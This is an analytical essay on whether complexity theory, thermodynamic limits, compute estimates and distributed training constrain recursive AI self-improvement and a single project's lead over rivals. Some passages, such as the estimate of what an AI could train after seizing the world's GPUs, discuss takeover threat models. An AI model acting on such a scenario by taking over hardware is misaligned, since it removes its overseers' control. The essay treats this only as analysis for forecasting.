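OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as roughly 2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. That exponent eventually becomes smaller than cn, however small c is. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had a simpler, 18-page refutation a month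 later.

These algorithms only start to help on enormous inputs. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (a clause is one of the formula's conditions). For a simple class of formulas, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) lowered the size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older ones from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can help with 3-SAT in general below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

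The theory built on the hypothesis needed little repair. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the limits derived from it also follow from a weaker 1990 hypothesis, though with slightly smaller exponents. The new algorithms don't contradict this weaker hypothesis.

Matrix multiplication matters more for AI, because it makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model. Aaronson reports that another of OpenAI's October results lowered the exponent in the number of steps it takes from about 2.37 to 9/4. The exponent can't fall below 2, since multiplying two n × n matrices means writing down n² numbers. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n^(9/4) is 10⁹ and n² is 10⁸, so lowering the exponent further could save at most another factor of ten, ignoring constants. The schoolbook method takes n³ steps, or 10¹². AI chips mostly still use it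 or something close to it, because the algorithms with the lowest exponents have enormous constants. If a project found a low-exponent algorithm with small constants, it might multiply large matrices hundreds of times faster than its rivals. No theorem rules this out, but the search for practical versions has made only modest gains since 1969.

### Do these limits rule out runaway intelligence?

In a passage that Gwern quotes, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the difficulty of designing minds would limit an AI's ability to improve itself. He compares the task to computational chemistry, which remains difficult even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. An AI of intelligence 2 does two units in the time its human designers would take to do one, so in that time it can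 design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4. That is only 70% of its own intelligence, and Naam concludes that self-improvement would fizzle out. He thinks the difficulty might even grow exponentially, as it seems to for exact solutions to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

But as Gwern points out, an AI can produce an equally intelligent mind by copying its own files. Naam gets a lower figure because he holds the amount of work fixed. If the AI works twice as long or gets twice the hardware, it does four units of work, which is enough to design its equal. With still more time or hardware, it can design something better. Rising difficulty slows improvement, but whether it makes self-improvement fade out depends on how quickly difficulty rises compared with the AI's ability to do research. Complexity theory doesn't provide either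 rate.

Gwern also breaks the general argument into steps and thinks that, although the argument is valid, every step is doubtful or false. According to the argument, most tasks that require intelligence are NP-hard or worse, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the next best. Solving these brings slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run.

The first step confuses the worst case with the typical one. A travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities has more than 10³⁸⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible routes, yet researchers have found the shortest. For a problem with 1,904,711 cities around the world, by 2007 they had found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. SAT solvers have handled planning problems with over 90 million clauses. The simplex algorithm for linear programming can take exponentially many steps on problems designed to slow it down,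 but it is usually fast on real ones. Its success is one of the three puzzles Kalai discusses in *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* (2018).

The later steps ignore competition. In chess, Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2,882 − 3,358)/400)) ≈ 0.94.

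If Komodo won 94% of its games against Carlsen and lost the rest, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Neither can play perfect chess, but that limit wouldn't stop Komodo from beating Carlsen almost every time. Similarly, a shipping company that plans its routes 1% or 2% better than its competitors may have a decisive advantage if everyone's profit margin is only a few per cent.

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, made a related argument that people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work" because some mathematics will always be difficult for computers. Gwern replied that chess and Go are also computationally hard, and computers had already beaten the best human players. Mathematics is also a weaker example now that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's model has proved the Unique Games Conjecture.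 Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as calling OpenAI's construction "some alien craziness". Proving theorems may get exponentially harder as proofs get longer, for people as well as computers.

Complexity shouldn't be ignored altogether. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Complexity no bar to AI* calls it a decent rule of thumb, since sorting is easy in theory and in practice, and simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both. The commenter thinks the best guide is how hard it is to find an approximate answer in an average case. By this standard, most logistics is fairly easy, but breaking a good cipher is hard, because its designers have tried to make every key hard to find and a nearly correct key is useless. Gwern notes that intelligence agencies usually steal keys or exploit bugs instead of attacking the mathematics.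 An AI could do the same, but it would then depend on its rivals' mistakes, which they could use AI to find first.

Gwern's case against Naam and Myhrvold is strong, but it doesn't favour a small project in particular. If a slight advantage is enough to win, a pool of computers that is slightly ahead because of its hardware also wins.

### Is there a highest possible intelligence?

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, discussed this question in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He separated speed from intelligence, since a mind running a thousand times faster would have the same thoughts sooner, not better ones. To ask whether intelligence itself has an upper bound, he needed a way to measure it. He and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had proposed the score

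Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is an agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The "no free lunch" result follows from giving all problems equal weight. Hutter and Legg gave simple environments more weight, and on their measure some agents are much better than others.

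No agent can score above 1 on this measure either, because V never exceeds 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. Hutter had earlier defined an agent called AIXI, which considers every program that could explain its observations and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the best possible score, but no computer can run it. A limited version considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps, and needs about t × 2ˡ steps for each decision. Each extra bit doubles the work, so this way of approaching the best score quickly becomes impractical.

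Hutter's bound rules out endless growth in this kind of intelligence, but it may not stop one competitor from getting far ahead of the others. The score has a maximum because the rewards do. A chess player can't do better than win every game, but a player who does so has the largest possible advantage over opponents. The bound also leaves open how far humans and current AI systems are from the maximum. Most adults have already reached it at noughts and crosses, so no superintelligence could beat them, but hardly anyone thinks the same is true of scientific research.

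### How a limit shrinks a lead

Let A_max be the highest algorithmic efficiency that is possible on some task. The leader's efficiency A₁ can't exceed it, so

A₁ / A₂ ≤ A_max / A₂,

where A₂ is the rivals' efficiency. If the rivals have reached a thousandth of the maximum, the leader could in principle be 1,000 times ahead, more than enough to beat a pool with 40 times its hardware. If they have reached a fifth of it, the leader can be at most five times ahead, and a pool that can use all its hardware on the task will win.

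A leader close to the limit can hardly improve, while its rivals still can. Suppose the leader is at 90% of the maximum and the rivals are at 1%, so the lead is 90-fold. If the rivals double their efficiency every year, the lead falls below 40-fold after about 14 months, and the pool overtakes the leader. Even if the leader reached the maximum in the meantime, the pool would overtake it only two months later.

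The leader could respond by moving to tasks where the limit is still far away, and AI research may well be one of them. Nobody knows A_max for training a language model or for doing research. But efficiency has recently grown about sixfold a year. If that continued for five years, the gain would be almost 8,000-fold, which is possible only if today's algorithms are at least that far below the maximum. No known mathematical result rules this out, though the energy computation requires may limit what any algorithm can do on real chips.

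## How far are brains and chips from physical limits?

Every computation on a real machine uses energy, so physics as well as mathematics could limit how far an AI can improve. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The reason for the limit is that physics never destroys information. When a computer resets a memory cell, the old value ends up in the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat.

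The limit applies only to erasing information. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space. It carries its data any distance without using more energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving. Even arithmetic has no minimum energy requirement if the machine erases nothing and could run every step backwards, which engineers call reversible computing.

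### Why chips use so much more

An H100 draws about 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 240 million times Landauer's limit for one bit. The newer B200 performs 2.5 times as many operations per second on about 1,000 watts, so the figure falls to 140 million. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and discarding them erases only 32 bits, so in principle both chips use millions of times more energy than the limit requires.

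Part of the excess energy is needed for reliability. A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier E, and heat pushes the bit over the barrier with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). About 2% of bits go wrong with a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (eV), and about one in 10¹⁷ with a barrier of 1 eV. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. If half of them switched 1.8 billion times a second, it would make about a thousand errors a second at 1 eV and one every two days at 1.5 eV. Ordinary chips lose this energy as heat at every switch, so their practical minimum is 55 to 85 times Landauer's limit.

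Wires are the other large use of energy. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on GPUs and studied neuroscience, estimates that an ordinary wire loses about 1 eV per bit for every nanometre, or roughly 10⁻¹³ joules per bit for every millimetre. At that rate, fetching a 16-bit number from memory three centimetres away would take as much energy as 70 operations on an H100.

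Cannell estimated that the GPUs of 2021 used only about 10 to 100 times the minimum energy for a conventional chip. The same calculation for an H100 gives a minimum of about 12 watts, assuming that half its transistors switch in each cycle and each switch takes 1 eV. The real chip uses 60 times that. If only a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, it uses about 300 times the minimum.

### Cannell's case against a sudden leap

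In a 2021 passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Yudkowsky wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again. He also expected the brain's software to be far from optimal.

Cannell thinks the ions are necessary. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second on about 10 watts. Each operation is roughly a multiplication by a strength stored in the synapse. Because single ions are noisy, a synapse needs about 100,000 of them to multiply with 8-bit precision. At 0.1 eV per ion, that comes to between 0.16 and 1.6 watts for the whole brain, and the wiring needs about another watt. The brain's energy use would then be within about a factor of ten of the minimum for a machine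 of its kind. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave less than 1 eV for each synaptic operation, which isn't enough for one reliable switch.

His conclusion about takeoff depends on how close the brain is to the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. If the brain were a million times short of the frontier, AI hardware could still improve a millionfold after matching it, and an AI might compress decades of that progress into a short time. If the brain is already near the frontier, matching it uses up most of the available gains.

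Cannell's argument about software is less quantitative. Evolution has tried out neural circuits for half a billion years, and AI researchers arrived at similar designs by a different route, so he doubts that a radically better one remains to be found. He draws a comparison with old games consoles, whose programmers soon got nearly all the performance they could from each new machine. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he reports finding room for "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude of software improvement, and expects developers to need much of it just to reach powerful AI. A commenter who broadly agrees expects one to three orders of magnitude from software before AI needs new hardware. About two of them would arrive over six to twelve months, which is still fast, though much slower than the hours or days Yudkowsky describes.

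If efficiency grew between threefold and sixfold a year from 2023 to 2026, software has already contributed 1.4 to 2.3 orders of magnitude. An estimate of one order of magnitude in total now looks too low, though this doesn't refute Cannell, who allowed for large gains on the way to human-level AI.

The limit he put on what an AI could gain by seizing hardware has also weakened. In 2023 he counted fewer than a million suitable GPUs in the world. He assumed that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP and that each further level takes ten times more. At the upper figure, even an AI that controlled every GPU couldn't train a system one level above human in a week. The world now has about 44 million H100-equivalents, which could perform 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a week, enough to train a system two levels above human. This still assumes that an AI could take over all of them and use them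 as one machine.

### Is the brain near the limit?

DaemonicSigil argues that Cannell mixes up physics and engineering. A machine can recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place, so reliably erasing the bit still needs to dissipate only kT ln 2. A computer also doesn't have to multiply with noisy ions. The minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is less than 0.32 eV, compared with thousands of eV for Cannell's synapse. Superconducting wires, which already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, could carry signals with almost no loss.

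Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional machines, which waste the energy of every bit they erase, and he agreed to state this more carefully. This settles most of the argument about physics. The brain is very far from Landauer's limit, but it may be close to the best its materials allow.

Outside experts' views roughly fit this picture. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert, known for the "no free lunch" theorem, presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's energy use, given how much energy it consumes. He also says that most statistical physicists regard reversible computing as a non-starter. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller,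 Better* suggests that the axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals, may already be at or near its physical limit.

### Is energy the right measure?

Byrnes raised a more damaging objection in the comments on *Brain Efficiency*. The first AI to match the brain could be far less efficient, because developers are willing to run it on huge banks of GPUs. It could then improve through better code, more training or more chips. None of these requires more energy-efficient chips, and such chips would arrive too slowly for a takeoff of days or months anyway. The relevant limit is how much research an AI can do with the machines and money available.

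Another commenter, Vaniver, compared birds and aeroplanes. A bird flies very efficiently per calorie, but a jet gets from New York to London much sooner, and fuel is cheap. Cannell estimated that a human-level AI on GPUs would use about a kilowatt, a hundred times the brain's power. He put the cost, including cooling, at $2,000 a year, a small fraction of a researcher's salary. He conceded that energy would not be the tight constraint on early human-level AI, though he still expects it to limit growth later. At 700 watts each, 44 million H100s draw about 31 gigawatts, just under 1% of the world's electricity, so the number of chips could grow about a hundredfold before they used all of it.

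Energy per operation also doesn't limit how much algorithms can improve. Merge sort saves energy by making fewer comparisons, although each one uses as much energy as before. A program can't change how much energy a transistor uses, and Yudkowsky's self-improving AI didn't need to. Only Cannell's argument about software is directly relevant to what such an AI could do with the chips it already has.

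That argument overlooks algorithms that take too many sequential steps for a brain to run. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and people recognise an image in less than a second, so the brain has time for perhaps a hundred steps in a row. As a commenter points out, evolution could not have found an algorithm that needs far fewer operations but takes 1,000 steps in sequence. A chip could run such an algorithm easily. Cannell answers that chips also depend on parallel work, because a processor that did one thing at a time would waste nearly all of its billions of transistors. This is a good reason to doubt purely serial designs, but many designs lie between that extreme and the brain.

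### How much compute does a human-level mind need?

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). His main method multiplies the brain's number of synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) by the signals each receives per second (0.1 to 1) and the FLOP a computer might need to imitate each signal's effect (1 to 100), which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and less than 10% likely that matching it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

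Landauer's limit suggests an upper bound on the brain's computation. A brain that uses 20 watts can erase at most 20 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹), or 7 × 10²¹, bits a second. If every FLOP requires at least one erasure, the brain does the equivalent of at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight. The bound is also very loose, because much of the brain's energy goes into moving signals along fibres, which in principle requires no erasure.

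Byrnes gives lower figures in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound on what AGI needs, and thinks it 75% likely that a 2023 gaming PC would be enough after a few years of work on efficiency. He argues that programmers can write the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. He compares this to emulating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console. Imitating its circuits almost perfectly took a 3 GHz computer, but emulators that merely ran the games well worked on 25 MHz machines in the 1990s. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could probably fit a human-level mind onto a much weaker chip, the Intel 286 from 1982.

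The estimates imply very different numbers of minds on the world's present AI chips:

| Estimate | FLOP/s per mind | H100s per mind | Minds on 44 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 0.01 | 4.4 billion |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 440 million |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 44 million |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 440,000 |
| Forecasters on the site Metaculus, median in early 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 300 | about 150,000 |
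| Carlsmith, less than 10% likely to need more | 10²¹ | 1 million | 44 |

Memory may constrain a small project more than arithmetic does. Cannell thinks a brain-sized model needs about 1,000 times more memory than one GPU has. It would then take about a thousand GPUs to run even one copy, though they could run a thousand copies at once. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores less than 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on a gaming GPU. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. A mind of that size would need two H100s. If Byrnes is right, almost anyone could run one, but if Cannell is right, it would take a cluster worth tens of millions of dollars.

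### Do language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people?

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that language models need very roughly 100,000 times more computation to learn than a person does by adulthood. They take 10²⁴ FLOP for human learning (10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 32 years). For the language model, they assume a future GPT-6 that takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train and is as capable as a person.

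Both numbers are estimates. Carlsmith's range for the brain implies 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over a human lifetime, so the gap could be anywhere from a thousandfold to ten-millionfold. The 10²⁹ comes from extrapolating the growth in training compute, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If those models were as capable as people, the gap would be at most about 100-fold. They aren't yet, so the gap for a model that could do everything a person can may be larger.

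This also explains much of the disagreement with Cannell. He puts a human lifetime at 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, but he expects a human-level AI to need only 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how inefficient the first human-level AI will be, rather than how much better software could get. The modest training runs of 2026 support Cannell's numbers and suggest that developers have already closed part of the gap.

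The comparison has other problems. A child starts with an evolved brain, and the lifetime figure leaves out the computation evolution took to produce it. A language model learns far more facts than any person, so some of its extra computation goes into learning them. Developers also train a model once and copy it. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a million instances, the training computation per instance is 10²⁰ FLOP, 10,000 times less than a human upbringing takes. The gap also depends on the subject. Cannell estimates that AlphaZero needed about 40,000 games to reach the level of a human Go champion, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years, although it examined many more possible moves in each game.

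Even so, the brain is good evidence that better learning algorithms are possible, and it needn't be the best possible learner. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that, unlike many AI models, it can't reuse what it learns in one place everywhere else, so it has to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the visual field. It may also stop learning much too early. If the rules for training language models applied to brains, a brain of our size would ideally learn from about 10,000 times more experience than a lifetime provides.

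In a race on existing machines, software might therefore match the brain's learning efficiency, which is not an upper limit. Suppose that one project learned as efficiently as a person, using 10²⁴ FLOP, while its rivals needed 10²⁶ for the same abilities. That 100-fold advantage would be enough for the owner of the largest data centre, who faces a pool 40 times as large. The owner of a site like Horinger faces a pool more than 500 times as large, and would need either a bigger gap between the brain's efficiency and the rivals' or an algorithm better than the brain's.

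## Can a large pool use all its hardware on one problem?

Rivals that own 40 or 500 times as many chips as the leader can rarely use them all on the same task at once, so comparing chip counts can overstate their advantage. Some steps have to wait for the results of others, distant sites take time to exchange data, and thousands of AI instances may repeat each other's work.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that nobody can divide soon takes up most of the time. If N machines share a fraction f of the work, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

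1 / (1 − f + f/N).

Suppose a job takes one machine 100 hours, and many machines can share 95 of them. A million machines finish that part in a third of a second, but the other five hours remain, so the speed-up is

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/1,000,000) ≈ 20.

Forty machines would be 13.6 times as fast as one, and 500 would be 19.3 times as fast, so the remaining 999,500 add little speed. A rival with only 100 machines, but an algorithm that halves the time for the undivided part, would need two and a half hours for that part and 57 minutes for the rest. It would finish about an hour and a half before the pool.

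In the RSA-260 record, sieving took about 78% of the computing time. A pool that sieved instantly but did everything else as Lu did would have finished at most four and a half times as fast.

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the same formula to scientific progress. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, science speeds up by a factor of about 1.65, and infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.67. He admits this is simplistic.

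Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size, but extra hardware is often more useful for doing a bigger job than for finishing a small one sooner. A pool of a million machines could take on a job with a million times as much divisible work and the same five hours of work that can't be divided. It would finish in 100 hours, with all its machines busy for 95 of them.

### What distance costs

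Signals between sites can't travel faster than light does in glass fibre. Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training* puts the delay over 1,000 km at about 5 milliseconds each way. An H100 can perform 10¹³ operations while it waits for a reply. If a calculation had a billion sequential steps that each needed a reply from the other site, the machines would spend 116 days waiting, however many there were.

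Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second, is a separate problem, and money can solve more of it. When a model is trained at several sites, each site usually trains a complete copy on different text. After every batch of text, the sites exchange the changes they have calculated for each parameter and average them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange for DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days over home internet connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training needed about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

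### Training one model at many sites

The main solution is to communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy for H steps before contacting the others. With M sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m),

where θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round and θ_m is site m's copy at the end. The system uses Δ to update the shared model, sends the result to every site, and starts the next round. Epoch AI reports that H can be as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication 500-fold.

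The copies drift apart between rounds, and this gets worse with more sites. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the effect with H set to 30. For a model with 35 million parameters, training eight copies raised the loss by 3.9% compared with training a single copy by the usual method. For a model with 2.4 billion parameters, the increase was only 1.1%, and training two copies gave a slightly lower loss than the usual method.

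Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so even a 1.1% higher loss means that a lot of compute was wasted. Judging by the difference between the study's two largest fully tuned models, the usual method could have reached the same loss with about 79% of the compute, so eight sites did the work of a little over six. Epoch AI estimates a larger penalty, with eight sites needing 1.5 times as much compute as the usual method, and extrapolates this to six times as much for 10,000 sites. Extending both estimates in the same way to 40 sites gives a factor of 1.5 to 2, so 40 data centres the size of Colossus 2 would do the work of 20 to 26. The real penalty might be smaller because it shrinks as models grow, but nobody has published a test with 40 sites of that size.

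Hardware failures are another reason to let sites work separately. If each chip fails once a year, a pool of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In ordinary training every chip waits for all the others, so one failure stops them all. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated such a pool. It spent 58% of its time on useful work when it trained as a single group and paused to drop failed chips, and 88% when they split it into eight groups that didn't wait for each other. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained either way did about equally well on tests.

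The same system can use spare machines that are added partway through a run. In one experiment, the researchers doubled the number of chips for half of the computation. Ordinary training became no faster, because moving the model to the new machines and exchanging data with them took as much time as the extra chips saved. The new method finished in 75% of the original time, the same as if the work had been divided perfectly among the chips.

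*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The paper's method was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been over the same links. In a simulation with eight data centres, it needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for the conventional method.

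A single large site loses some of its capacity too. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's cluster in Ohio, where hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings work as one machine. The cluster had one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, which would mean one every 28 minutes for a run on 100,000 GPUs. Even so, Meta's engineers kept it doing useful work more than 85% of the time in pretraining and more than 90% in reinforcement learning.

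Power and cooling limits give the biggest companies a reason to spread training across several sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that link clusters in different regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Distance therefore seems a modest handicap in training for a company that owns all its sites. It is a much bigger handicap for strangers who pool their computers over ordinary internet connections.

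### How far have internet volunteers got?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" only for training that one organisation coordinates across distant sites. Decentralised training has no central owner, so it is closer to what a pool of many independent parties would do, but so far it has been done on a much smaller scale.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest collaborative run of this kind, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, averaging 16.9, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

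Participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of the usual 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. They kept a record of what they had left out and added it to later rounds. Each 20 minutes of training was followed by a 70-second exchange, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet, the figure was 82.1% with a model one-seventh the size.

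Strangers might also cheat, for example by copying someone else's work to collect the reward. A validator program tested whether each contribution improved the model, and whether it helped more on the text assigned to the participant than on other text. Participants who failed the second test lost points.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests, though LLaMA-2-70B was trained on almost twice as much text. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B took only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is 200 times less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the level that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. Twenty participants with eight B200s each have the equivalent of 400 H100s, less than one hundred-thousandth of the world's AI chips.

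Other groups report training larger models or opening the training to more people. 0G, a company that sells decentralised computing, says its DiLoCoX framework reached 107 billion parameters in 2025, though it describes this as a demonstration of a framework, not a finished model like Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* also announces pretraining at the hundred-billion-parameter scale. It points out that when every participant must hold the whole model, the one with the least memory limits its size. A machine that qualified for Covenant-72B cost about $50 an hour, which excluded almost everyone. Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs of various kinds, but its model had only 7.5 billion parameters.

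At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI training runs over the internet used a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so the gap would close in five or six years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubted that volunteers could find enough chips for that. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt data centre. Decentralised networks could therefore become much larger, but they would need to pay contributors, as Bitcoin does.

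Reinforcement learning suits a scattered pool better than pretraining does. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and separate machines can generate these using a copy of the model that is a few updates old. The INTELLECT-2 project combined attempts from more than 800 machines. The machines that generated the attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. As companies shift more of their compute to reinforcement learning, the slow connections between sites matter less.

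### Can many weak runs match one strong run?

A pool doesn't have to train a better model. It could run an inferior one many more times on the same problem. Suppose the leader's model solves a problem in half of its attempts and the pool's model in 1%. If the attempts are independent, the pool needs k of them to have the same chance, where

1 − 0.99ᵏ = 0.5, or k = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69.

If each attempt takes the same amount of computation, a pool with 40 times the leader's hardware can make 40 attempts in the time the leader makes one. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the pool has a 33% chance of at least one success. With 500 times the hardware, its chance is over 99%. But if the model's success rate is 0.1%, the pool needs almost 700 attempts for a 50% chance, and if the rate is zero, more attempts don't help.

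These calculations assume that someone can recognise a correct answer. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but nobody can immediately check a business strategy. Without a test, nobody can tell which of the pool's 69 answers to use. Choosing the most common one helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, collecting more answers makes the most common answer more likely to be wrong.

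Checking intermediate steps helps even more. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. If it can check only the final result, it needs 1,024 complete attempts on average. If it can check each step before going on, it needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all.

Recent measurements fit this pattern. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens that AI agents could use on each task. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results by about 25% on software tasks, where an agent can run its code and see whether it works. About 8% of the narrow cybersecurity tasks needed a limit of at least 10 million. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI attributes the difference between tasks to how well agents can check their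 own work.

The institute also measured the longest cybersecurity tasks a model could complete with at least 80% success, judging length by the time a skilled person needs. At the frontier, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. For one somewhat weaker recent model, the same increase in tokens raised it from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, so the weaker model with 50 million tokens could handle longer tasks than the frontier could with 2.5 million. If its curve kept rising at the same rate, the weaker model would need around 400 million tokens to match the frontier's 14 hours, eight times as many as the frontier used. A pool with 40 times the hardware could process that many tokens.

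However, the gap between the two grew slightly when both received more tokens, from a factor of 3 to 3.5. AISI finds more generally that newer models make better use of extra compute, so a leader with a better model may also gain more from each chip it adds.

Many short attempts may also not replace one long one. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Thirty attempts of a million tokens each would all have stopped too early. If a model had to produce 30 million tokens one after another at 100 a second (an invented speed), it would need about three and a half days. Extra copies wouldn't shorten that time, but a faster chip or a model that needed fewer tokens would.

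### Trammell's limit on parallel research

AI research is the task that matters most for a widening lead, and the economist Phil Trammell thinks standard models overstate how well it can be divided. A factory with twice the workers, machines and materials can make twice as many robots by doing everything twice, but a second copy of the same discovery is almost worthless. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell concludes that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

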